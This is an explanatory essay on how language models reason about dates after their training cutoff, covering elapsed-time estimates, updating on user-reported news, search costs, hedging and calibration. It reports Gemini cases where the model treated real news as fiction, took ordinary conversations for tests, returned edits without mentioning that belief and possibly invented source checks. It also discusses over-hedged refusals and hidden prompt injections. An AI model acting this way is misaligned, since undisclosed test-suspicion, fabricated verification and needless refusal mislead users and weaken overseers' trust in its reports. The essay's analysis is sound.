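Suppose that, grouped by the false dates, 60% of predictions are pessimistic in crisis months and 30% in calm months. If grouping the same predictions by their true dates gives 40% and 38%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 2. This would mean that the model's pessimism followed the false dates more than the data.

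For Claude Haiku 4.5 this difference was 49.5 percentage points, the largest of any model. When Jia removed the dates, Haiku named the right year from the data only 20% of the time, so it was probably not just recognising the figures. Jia found clear effects from both true and false dates in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. In the three 2024 models where Jia could measure the effect of a true date, there was none. One of those, Llama 3.1 70B, could recall economic outcomes up to its stated cutoff, but adding the date did not make it use them.

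The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Running one Qwen model at a different numerical precision cut the measured effect of a true date from 19.3 points to 5.6, but the effect of a false date persisted. Jia also couldn't identify what in the newer models' training made them so responsive to dates.

Even so, this is good evidence that many recent models give weight to a date in the prompt, sometimes more than to the data next to it. Both Gemini 2.5 models responded to dates, so it is odd that users found it so hard to get Gemini 2.5 to accept the real date. One difference is that Jia's crisis dates were all in the past, so training text could describe what had happened. For a date after the cutoff, training text contains only plans, forecasts and fiction.

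### When Gemini did not believe the date

The best-known case of a model disputing the date comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model accused him of trying to trick it when he told it the date. He then showed it news articles, images and search results, but Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways".

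Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised, writing, "My internal clock was wrong." Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, according to his account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. The case is weak evidence about putting the date in the prompt, because the system prompt may not have contained the right date.

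In November 2025, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported on the forum LessWrong that Gemini 3 had taken the date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, to be in the future. Mowshowitz's review quotes from her account. When Blair asked the model to edit her factual articles, it treated them in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario" and classed GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as imaginary. It returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

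Web search didn't always help. An earlier forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, quotes a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 maintained that the current date was June 20, 2024. It claimed to have checked this with the New York Times and the Associated Press, though it may have invented the checks. It also treated its failure to open pages with later dates as further confirmation.

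In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman described similar reasoning by Gemini 3 Pro in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it treated the search results as "alternate reality or satire" because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. When Kaufman asked about the leading language models, it dismissed GPT-5.2 as speculative.

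Another of his questions was about a radio show that the vice president had hosted. Gemini treated the search results as simulated and the question as a test. The prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, which Gemini took as further evidence of a test. That inference was backwards, because a model should expect to see a date after its cutoff.

Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, after spending time and computation on imagined scenarios. The same confusion could do more harm in other work. An editor who thinks an article is fiction has little reason to check its facts, and a model that treats a conversation as a test may not behave as it would with real users. Neither Blair nor Kaufman measured such effects, and both saw only the summaries of Gemini's reasoning that Google provides.

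### Why might a model doubt the present?

One proposed cause is the training text. Before a year begins, almost everything people write about it is a forecast, a plan or fiction. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives a January 2025 cutoff for every model it lists, so Gemini 3's training text would have contained very little news from 2025. A model trained on that text could learn that detailed accounts of late 2025 are usually invented. Gemini's descriptions of newer models as "speculative" and Jia's finding that dates call up what a model has learned about a period both fit this explanation.

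This can't be the whole explanation, because every model's training text has the same limitation. Kaufman uses models from several companies at work, and he singled out Gemini for this problem.

Blair suggested another cause, that Google had used too much reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training. If many of the training tasks resembled tests, the model might learn to treat every situation as a test. Doing so could also raise its scores, which would give Google little reason to correct it.

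Blair reported that Gemini often put the probability that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. Even on an ordinary coding task, it gave a 10% to 65% chance that someone was evaluating it. These figures support the claim that Gemini 3 was unusually suspicious, but not Blair's explanation of why. Mowshowitz reports a benchmark result that may be related. When Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 88% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Training that discourages "I don't know" might also make a model too quick to settle on a year, but this is a guess.

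The older Gemini 2.5 cases suggest that both causes could contribute. When Gemini 2.5 rejected the date in April 2025, it mostly attributed the date to typing mistakes and faulty clocks, and mentioned a test only as a possibility. Gemini 3's reasoning was much more likely to treat the date as fiction or simulation. Training text may explain why both models treated the year as 2024, and later training may explain how they interpreted evidence against that. Google could check this by giving the same dated prompts to versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning.

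Another suggestion is that Google trained Gemini to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions or false claims in text that the model reads. A model with that training might well distrust surprising articles. The accusations against Karpathy fit this idea, but nobody has offered direct evidence for it.

Google acknowledges a related weakness in its cloud guide to Gemini 3, warning that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. Its example is a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional. A true report from late 2025 could look like the same kind of contradiction to a model whose training text ended that January.

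Google's remedy is to tell the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth. That could make the model accept the date, but it would also stop it from using what it learned in training. In its sample wording, Google goes further and tells the model to treat any detail missing from the text as "completely untruthful". The wording ends with an instruction to report missing information as unavailable, but a model that took the earlier words literally could deny real events.

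It is unclear whether newer Gemini models still doubt the date. Google's developer guide gives Gemini 3.1 the same January 2025 cutoff as Gemini 3, so the later model has a longer gap between its cutoff and its release. According to Google's *Understand prompt design*, the Gemini 2.5 models were due to shut down in October 2026, and developers should move to newer ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. The reports from Karpathy, Blair and Kaufman all predate Gemini 3.7 Flash.

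A later cutoff should help for a while. *FinCutBench* found that one recent Gemini model's knowledge ran to March 2026, so its training text would have covered 2025 as ordinary news. But if people are still using that model in 2027, its training text will contain almost nothing about 2027 except predictions, just as Gemini 3's contained almost nothing else about 2025.

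## How should a model estimate what has happened since its training?

A model with no date in its prompt can still make a sensible guess at one. If C is the cutoff, D the delay before release and S the time the model stays in service, the date on an average day of use is about

N ≈ C + D + S/2

The last term assumes that people use the model equally often throughout its time in service.

### How far past the cutoff is the present?

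The delay between a model's training cutoff and its release varies a lot. Google gives Gemini 3 Pro a January 2025 cutoff, and its list of API changes dates the launch to 18 November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* dates the release to 3 September. The longest delay in the table comes from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026).

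| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | End of May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 |

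Jozefiak lists 20 models that were current in September 2026. Ten have a published cutoff, and the median delay between cutoff and release for those ten is about five months. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, but Google then released several models in succession with the same January 2025 cutoff, so the delay grew with each one. A model that knows which company made it can therefore estimate its own delay more accurately than by using the overall median.

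Time in service varies even more. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release, which means it announces a retirement date, at least 60 days away for public models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 twelve months after the date in its name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen months and Claude Haiku 3 after twenty-five. Google shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro in less than four months. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gives the model's cutoff as 1 October 2023, so the time since the cutoff will by then exceed 39 months.

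If a model is released five months after its training cutoff and stays in service for fourteen months, the period it hasn't seen grows from five months to nineteen, and its best single guess for the current date is a year after the cutoff. Similarly, the midpoint between Claude Fable 5's published release date and its earliest possible retirement date is 9 December 2026, a little over ten months after its cutoff. Fable 5 could not have learned those dates in training, but it could have learned how long after their cutoffs earlier models were released and how long they stayed in service.

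A released model that takes its training cutoff as the current date is certain to be wrong, and even the cutoff's year is often a poor guess. If a model's training text ends in June 2026, the same figures imply that it will be used between the end of November 2026 and the end of January 2028, and twelve of those fourteen months fall in 2027. If it has to give a year, it should therefore give 2027, although that would be wrong in its first weeks of use. Models also tend to guess too early a date for their own cutoffs, so a model that has only its own guess should start from a later date.

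The average of S needs some care, because long-lived models answer more questions. Suppose that one model lasts 4 months and another 25, roughly the times for the Gemini 3 Pro preview and Claude Haiku 3, and that people use each equally often every month. Half the average lifetime is about 7 months. But most of the questions go to the longer-lived model, and the average age of a model at the moment of answering is

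(4² + 25²) / (2 × (4 + 25)) ≈ 11 months

In practice, many people switch when a newer model comes out, which lowers this figure, though the published dates don't show by how much.

Clues in the conversation can narrow the estimate. If a user mentions that today is Tuesday 3 November, a model with a January 2026 cutoff can work out that the year is almost certainly 2026, because the date next falls on a Tuesday in 2037. A file that records an event from August 2026 shows that the present is no earlier than that month, if the file is genuine. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, by sphelps, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found what looked like version 7.0 of the Linux kernel on the user's computer and treated it as evidence of what had happened since its cutoff. It also said that the version number might be a typo or that the whole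 setting might be a test with a false date, and proposed checking a second machine or the kernel's website. Gemini 3 also suspected a test, but it dismissed the search results that could have settled the question.

Clues about the cutoff can mislead too. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5 point out that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so a cutoff given in an earlier message may be correct only for the model that wrote it.

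### Has it been decided yet?

Once a model has an estimate of the unseen period, it can estimate whether a matter that was open at the cutoff is still open. Suppose that a court has a chance p of ruling on a case in any given month. The chance that the case is still open after one month is 1 − p, after two months (1 − p)², and so on. The chance that the court has ruled within m months is therefore

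1 − (1 − p)^m

If p is 0.1 and m is 10, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A model in this position should think the court has probably ruled, even though it has never read about a ruling. The probabilities in the rest of this section are invented unless a source is named.

Uncertainty about the date changes the estimate only slightly. If the unseen period is equally likely to be any length from 4 to 16 months, the average chance of a ruling is 62%. This is a little below the figure for ten months because each additional month adds less to the chance than the one before.

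None of this shows who won. If observers at the cutoff gave the plaintiff an 80% chance of winning, and the timing of the ruling doesn't depend on who wins, there is now about a 52% chance that the plaintiff has won, a 13% chance that they have lost and a 35% chance that the case is still open. A claim that the plaintiff has won would be wrong almost half the time.

The right value of p depends on the kind of fact.

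| Matter | Chance of a change each month | Chance of a change after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Election with a fixed date | Almost none until the date | Almost none before the date, almost certain after it |
| Pending court case | 10% | 65% |
| Office that changes hands every four years on average | 2.1% | 19% |
| Location of a country's capital | 0.01% | 0.1% |

For a scheduled event, the model should compare the event's date with its estimate of today's date and allow for a small chance that the event was postponed. For a court case or a negotiation, counting the months since training is more useful. Facts that rarely change, such as the capital of France, need no warning that they may be out of date, since it would only distract the user.

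Assuming a constant monthly chance is a simplification that fails badly for some matters. Negotiators often settle just before a deadline, so the chance of a settlement may be tiny for months and then very high for a week. Some cases also move much faster than others. Suppose half of all cases have a 20% chance of ending each month and half have a 2% chance. Putting the average, 11%, into the formula gives a 69% chance that a case has ended after ten months, but the true figure is 54%, because most of the slow cases are still open. A dispute that had already lasted years by the cutoff is probably one of the slow ones, so the model should lower its estimate.

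Training text can also make p look too high. Paleka and colleagues point out that news mostly covers things that happen. A newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but is much less likely to report that schools in Washington are staying open. A model that estimated how often talks succeed by counting news stories would probably guess too high, because days without an agreement get less coverage.

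Questions with a deadline can often resolve early to only one answer. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve to yes at any time, but it can't resolve to no until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" could resolve early only to no, as it did when she died, because a yes would have had to wait until 2026. A model should therefore work out which answers are already possible before it estimates how likely each is.

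Several unresolved questions may also depend on the same event. In September 2024, the prospects for many American policies depended on who would win the presidency. Paleka and colleagues explain that a good forecaster would estimate each policy's chances under either winner and average the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A model that assumed one winner without saying so would give consistent answers that could all be wrong.

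Decisions can also be reversed. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and later restored it. A model that had learned only of the suspension could estimate how likely it was that the suspension had ended, but the formula covers only one change, so the estimate would not account for further restrictions that might have followed.

### When a user brings startling news

Suppose that a user mentions an event that would have astonished everyone at the model's cutoff. The model gives such an event a 0.2% chance of happening in any month, which comes to about 2% over ten months. It also judges that a user would be 50 times likelier to write this message if the event had happened than if it hadn't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that factor:

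2/98 × 50 ≈ 1.02

Odds of about one to one mean a probability of about 50%, so the model has no good reason to confirm or deny the event.

The answer depends heavily on the length of the unseen period.

| Unseen period the model assumes | Chance of the event before the report | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10 months | 2% | 50% |
| 16 months | 3.2% | 62% |

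A model that assumes its training text runs up to the present is in the top row. It has read no account of the event, so it concludes that the event didn't happen. No report can then raise its estimated probability of the event, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid looks like this kind of reasoning, although its actual unseen period was sixteen months.

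If a model has no record of a supposed event dated well before its training cutoff, that is strong evidence that the event didn't happen, because journalists would have covered it. A missing record is weaker evidence for events in the last few months before the cutoff, and no evidence either way for events after it.

Most news isn't surprising. If a user reports that one of two evenly matched parties won an election, the same factor of 50 raises the probability from a prior of about 50% to 98%, so the model can reasonably work on the assumption that the user is right. The difficulty arises mostly with events that seemed very unlikely at the cutoff.

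A second independent report multiplies the odds again and raises the probability of the startling event from about 50% to 98%. Ten websites that copied one story count as a single report. A model should also give a notice in the user's message less weight than the same notice in the system prompt, because users can add text that falsely claims to come from Anthropic, as Anthropic warns Opus 5.

Detail is harder to weigh as evidence that an event has happened. Paleka and colleagues examined forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this in advance, so the question's precision suggests that a body was found there. A small language model from 2021, fine-tuned on such questions, answered over 80% of the yes-or-no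 ones correctly without consulting any articles. But people can also make up details, so detail is much better evidence in a news archive than in a message from a stranger.

### Hoaxes and false premises

The factor of 50 was too high for a startling claim, because people who invent news tend to make it exciting. If the report is only five times as likely when the event is real as when it isn't, the probability of the event rises from 2% to 9%. A model that accepted every surprising report would therefore accept many hoaxes, as the models tested in *CANDY* often did.

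Newer models seem better at standing by what they know. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) reran the tests behind 50 published findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the original findings, that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, has largely disappeared in newer models. Six of the eleven findings on flattery and deception had faded to a fifth of their original strength or less. Another in that area had grown stronger, with models' praise now following the user's preference more than it did in the original study.

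This is encouraging, but only indirectly relevant to news from after training. A model that keeps a correct answer when challenged can draw on its training. It can't do that for a claim about last week, and firmness could make it worse by leading it to keep giving an answer that used to be correct. Queen and Zou also found that models remain susceptible, though less than before, to instructions hidden in the text they read, so a model that searches the web for confirmation can encounter the same problem there.

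A model's training cutoff can help it distinguish false claims from possible news. If a user claims that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, the model should correct the user, because its training text records that Bob Dylan won. If the user claims that Murakami won this year's prize, and the announcement came after the cutoff, the model has no record to check the claim against. Rejecting such claims would lead the model to deny some that are true, but treating the 2016 claim as possible news too would make it useless for checking facts.

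### When is a search worth its cost?

When a model thinks there is a 50% probability that an event has happened, the obvious way to find out is to search, but searching costs money and makes the user wait. Google announced that it would charge developers for using Google Search with Gemini 3 from 5 January 2026, and OpenAI charges each time a model calls a tool such as search.

Let q be the chance that the model's unaided answer is wrong, r the chance that a search would correct it, L the cost of a wrong answer and K the cost of the search. Searching is worthwhile when

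q × r × L > K

Suppose that a search costs 2 cents, including the user's time, and corrects 80% of wrong answers, and that a wrong answer costs the user a dollar. The model should then search whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.5%. It should look up who holds a four-year office, where its chance of being wrong is 19%, but not the name of a capital city, where the chance is 0.1%. If the user is about to act on the answer and a mistake would cost 100 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.025%, and the model should look up the capital too.

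This only works if the model starts with a reasonable q. A model that assumes no time has passed will set q close to zero for every fact it learned well and skip the searches it needs most.

A model gains nothing by searching for an outcome that can't exist yet. If it knows it is 2026, it needn't look up who won the 2028 presidential election, although it might search for the candidates. A model that doesn't know the date should usually look that up first, because one lookup improves its answers for the rest of the conversation. Jozefiak points out that the benefit ends with that conversation, because a model doesn't learn from the pages it retrieves.

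A model can't always decide whether to search. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared five assistants in September 2026 and found that all of their free versions included ordinary web search. OpenAI says ChatGPT decides when to search. Perplexity is built around searching. Vonk reports that Claude users have to switch search on for each conversation. Google doesn't explain when Gemini searches. A model without search has to rely on its estimate, even when a search would be valuable.

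### Reading a page from before the outcome

An old page can be useful because it moves the starting point of the estimate. In the court example, the model put the chance of a ruling at 65% after ten months. If it finds an article from two months ago that describes the case as still open, only two months are unaccounted for, and the chance falls to 19%. The model should interpret "next", "current" and "will" relative to the day the page was written, and then work out what could have changed since.

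It is often hard to tell when the text on a web page was written. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize. They explain that such errors occur because publishers update pages without changing the date, sidebars and comments add newer material around an old article, and search engines may have no record of when a page first appeared.

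A document's contents can be a better guide to its age than the date at the top. A passage can't be older than the latest event it reports, though an event mentioned in a sidebar doesn't help date the article beside it. One undated copy of Anthropic's overview of its models includes Claude Haiku 5.5 in the "current lineup" but not Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic usually sets a model's earliest retirement date one year after its release, so its retirement list implies that Haiku 5.5 was released on 7 October 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The copy therefore almost certainly dates from between those releases, and a model that reads it in December shouldn't conclude that Fable 5.1 is still the newest Fable model.

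A high search ranking doesn't show that a page is recent. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous during the pandemic. This is probably because search engines use people's later interests to rank old pages.

Wording about plans needs equally careful reading. Anthropic promised to retire Claude Haiku 4.5 "not sooner than" 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in December. Google listed Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement date as "not before" 16 October 2026, then announced in September that it would keep serving the 2.5 models to existing users until further notice. Both dates passed without a retirement because they were only the earliest possible dates. OpenAI's plan to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 is firmer. Someone who finds that notice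 in January should assume that the shutdown has probably happened, but can't confirm it from the notice alone.

Sometimes a search finds no outcome at all. Unlike a gap in the training text, this is evidence, and its strength depends on how much coverage the outcome would have received. Suppose that the model puts the chance of a ruling at 65% and that a search would find a report of any ruling 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the court has ruled falls to

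(0.65 × 0.1) / (0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35) ≈ 16%

For an obscure case, where a search would find an existing ruling only 30% of the time, a search that turns up nothing lowers the probability that the court has ruled to 57%. The model should then still think a ruling more likely than not.

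## What should a model say about an outcome it cannot confirm?

A model may search for a court ruling, find none, and still think the court has probably ruled. It could then describe the case as it stood at the training cutoff, decline to take a position, go along with what the user believes, or give a probability. Developers' published rules combine these policies, usually with advice to search first.

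### What developers tell their models

Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the present date. This instruction is useful because such a person would know it was no longer May. If someone from December asked them about the midterms, they would realise that the vote had taken place and that they had missed the result. For current news and officeholders, Anthropic tells Claude to give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be out of date, and point to web search. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the September prompt for a newer model, moves the cutoff to June 2026. It adds that when Claude has no real basis for a name, figure or fact, it should admit that it doesn't know instead of guessing.

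OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats outdated knowledge as one of several sources of uncertainty. A model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should be more explicit the less sure it is and the more serious a mistake would be.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The answer may have changed since the cutoff | Give the latest known answer, note that it may be out of date, suggest a search | Search, or hedge according to the doubt and the stakes |
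| The user reports something the model can't check | Neither confirm nor deny it | Don't change a factual answer just to agree with the user |
| The model has no basis for an answer | Admit it instead of guessing | "I don't know" or similar |
| Percentages | Not mentioned | Only on request |
| Caveats | Brief, mentioning the cutoff only when relevant | In conversational language, beside the doubtful part or at the end |

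These are targets that models may miss. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems to follow more closely.

Google's guides leave most of the wording to developers. *Gemini 3 Flash*, an unofficial copy of instructions for Google's own app, tells the model to "politely correct significant misinformation". That is sensible for old myths, but unless the model also has a rule like Anthropic's for claims from after the cutoff, it could mistake true news for misinformation and try to correct it.

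### When is a guess better than silence?

OpenAI ranks the possible results of answering from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't settle when a model should guess, because that depends on how far apart the five results are. Suppose, with invented values, that they are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −4 points. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, the average values are

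hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p)

confident answer: p − 4(1 − p)

A hedged answer is then better than no answer once p exceeds about 38%, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one only when p exceeds about 95%. Between those thresholds, the model should give its best guess and say that it is a guess. Where wrong answers do more harm, as in medicine or law, both thresholds rise.

For a pending event, such as the 2028 presidential election, the confident right answer is that there is no outcome yet.

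A model that stays silent also withholds information it has. Anthropic's rule against guessing applies only where Claude has no real basis for an answer, and a model trained on thousands of articles about a race has a basis for describing who was ahead. OpenAI makes a similar point with a hypothetical question about why one company wants to buy another. It marks down an answer that only calls everything speculation, and prefers one that gives the reported reasons and labels them as reports.

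Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that open-ended instructions such as "do not guess" may make the model fail at basic logic or arithmetic. For example, a model that took "do not guess" too literally might refuse to infer on 5 December that a vote due on 3 November has taken place.

OpenAI's preferred answer about the takeover also has a flaw. It ends, "As of now, there has been no official confirmation from either company." A model that has just searched could reasonably write that, but one working only from its training text could not, because the companies may have confirmed the deal after that text ended, which would make the statement false.

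### Too many warnings

Warnings can make an answer harder to find. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Anthropic also wants caveats kept short, but it tells Claude to say so wherever newer information could have superseded its knowledge. That could be true of almost anything, so a model that followed the instruction literally would add a warning even when naming the capital of France.

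OpenAI's test, whether the doubt should change what the user does, is easier to apply. Under this test, a model can add a few words of warning about who holds an office, but not about where a capital city is. OpenAI lists it as a minor fault when a model puts "If I remember correctly" before a correct answer that is widely available online. A warning on every answer wastes time and doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

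### When the user supplies the outcome

A model can reasonably neither confirm nor deny a startling claim that is about as likely to be true as false. That approach would have prevented ChatGPT's mistake about the raid on Venezuela, but it doesn't settle what the model should do next. Suppose a user mentions that a minister resigned yesterday and wants help with a letter to the successor. The model would be more useful if it provisionally accepted the claim, wrote the letter, and noted in a sentence that the resignation came after its training data ended. Replying only that it can't verify the resignation would do little for the user.

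Provisional acceptance can spread hoaxes, and the models tested in *CANDY* often went along with plausible misinformation. The seriousness of this depends on who will read the result. The person writing to the new minister can check the news, and a mistake would cause them some embarrassment. If someone asks for a social media post announcing that a bank has collapsed, readers will see the claim without the model's reservations, and some may withdraw their money. The model should search before writing that post. If it can't, it should refuse to present the collapse as fact, even if it would help with the letter on the same evidence.

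OpenAI's rule against flattery usefully limits how far a model should provisionally accept a user's claim. The facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. The model should therefore give the same account of what it knows whether the user asks "Who won the House?" or "Why did the Democrats win the House?" In answering the second question, it can also discuss likely reasons, assuming the user is right about the result.

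In August 2026 OpenAI revised the Spec to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The distinction is useful because a claim about events after the cutoff may be unsupported without being false. One example of gentle disagreement in the 2025 Spec involves a user who believes the Earth is flat, which no news could make true. A model that rejects claims about last week's events just as firmly will sometimes be wrong.

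### Five answers rewritten

Small changes in wording can change what a model claims. The cases in the table are for a model with a January 2026 cutoff that has the current date, 5 December 2026, but no search. All of them except the midterms are invented.

| Subject | Flawed answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Election | "The Democrats are expected to win the House in November." | "The midterms took place on 3 November, but I don't have the result. In January, the Democrats looked likely to win the House." |
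| Trial | "The court ruled for the plaintiff." | "The court hadn't ruled as of January. It probably has by now, and if so, the plaintiff probably won." |
| Product launch | "The phone comes out in April and costs $799." | "The company planned to release the phone in April at $799. It's probably on sale by now, but check the price." |
| War | "The two countries are at war, and the peace talks have failed." | "In January the two countries were still fighting and the talks had stalled. I can't tell what has happened since, so check official travel advice before you go." |
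| Office | "As an AI with a knowledge cutoff, I can't say who the minister is." | "Anna Berg was the minister in January and probably still is." |

In the election answer, the model can put the vote in the simple past tense because its fixed date has passed. "Are expected" presents a January forecast as though people still held it in December. The rewrite keeps the forecast because the user may find it useful, but dates it and puts it in the past tense.

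In the trial answer, "ruled" implies both that the court has decided and that the plaintiff won. The rewrite starts with the confirmed fact that there was no ruling by January, then uses a separate "probably" for whether the court has decided and for who won.

"Comes out" is the present tense English uses for scheduled events, and it was correct when the company announced the phone. By December it is wrong whether or not the launch went ahead, but "planned" is still true. The model can be fairly confident that the phone is on sale, since most announced products do appear, but companies change prices often, so the model adds a separate warning about the price. A single caveat for the whole answer would have implied that the launch and the price were equally uncertain.

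The war answer has the strongest hedge because a mistake could put the user in danger and the model has little basis for a guess. A model that knows only that talks had stalled by January also shouldn't say they "failed", since they could have resumed in February. The answer advises this user to check because they are planning a trip, and a student writing about the causes of the war wouldn't need that advice.

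In the office example, the flawed answer is too cautious. It gives the user no information, although the minister the model remembers has about an 81% chance of still being in office if ministers serve four years on average. The rewrite gives the name and a date, and the word "probably" is enough to convey the remaining uncertainty.

An "as of" date should be the date of the evidence. In a Model Spec example about the population of Paraguay, OpenAI marks down the answer that it "is currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census", because the figure is probably out of date. The fault lies mostly in "is currently". "Was 6,109,644 in the 2022 census" would be true in any later year, though still less useful than a newer figure. OpenAI's preferred answer, after a web search, gives the population "as of January 8, 2025" as approximately 6,972,807. That is better, but seven digits are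 a lot for an estimate, and OpenAI tells models elsewhere in the Spec to round numbers they are unsure of.

The date also covers only the statement it belongs to, so it could not excuse Perplexity's undated denial of the raid on Venezuela.

### Two kinds of doubt

"I'm not sure who won" could mean that the contest is over and the speaker missed the result, or that it's still going on. If it's over, the user can look up the result, but otherwise they have to wait or rely on a forecast. The Spec's list of causes of uncertainty makes much the same distinction, listing outdated information separately from predictions of future states.

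A model can be sure that an event has been resolved without knowing the outcome. Once election day has passed, it can be nearly certain that voters have decided, with no more idea of the winner than before. In the court case in the previous section, it was uncertain both whether the court had ruled and which side a ruling would favor, which together left a 52% chance that the plaintiff had already won.

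A model's answer loses information if it merges the doubt about whether the court has ruled with the doubt about who won. "The plaintiff has probably won" is barely true at 52%, and it leaves out the 35% chance that the court hasn't ruled. "I don't know what happened" leaves out that the plaintiff was a strong favourite. A lawyer preparing for a hearing mostly needs to know whether the case is still open, while an investor may care more about who is likely to win.

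### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Of all the claims it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should prove true. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

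Suppose that a model forecasts ten court cases, and the plaintiff wins eight of them.

| Probability given to the plaintiff each time | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 × 0.5² / 10 | 0.25 |
| 80% | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 100% | (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) / 10 | 0.20 |

The model scores best by reporting its honest probability. Claiming certainty that the plaintiff won worsens its score by 0.04, even though the plaintiff usually did win, and giving even odds worsens it by 0.09.

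Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but is useless to anyone who has to choose between them. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, so a forecaster who gave 90% to the events that happened and 10% to the rest would score 0.01.

Treating an open question as settled scores especially badly on this measure. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists this as a recurring fault in automated forecasters, whose developers repeatedly described bots that submitted near-certain forecasts because they took an open question to be resolved. If the evidence supports 60% and a bot submits 99%, its expected score is about 0.39, worse than the 0.24 expected from submitting 60%. The synthesis recommends an explicit check that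 the question is still open. It also found that among the winners of one tournament, bots that capped their most extreme forecasts tended to do better, probably because a cap limits the damage from such mistakes.

### How good are the forecasts?

The case for giving a probability is stronger if the probability is accurate, and the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and others are generated automatically from databases, such as those of share prices and economic figures.

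Language models' forecasts have improved quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead of the best models. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

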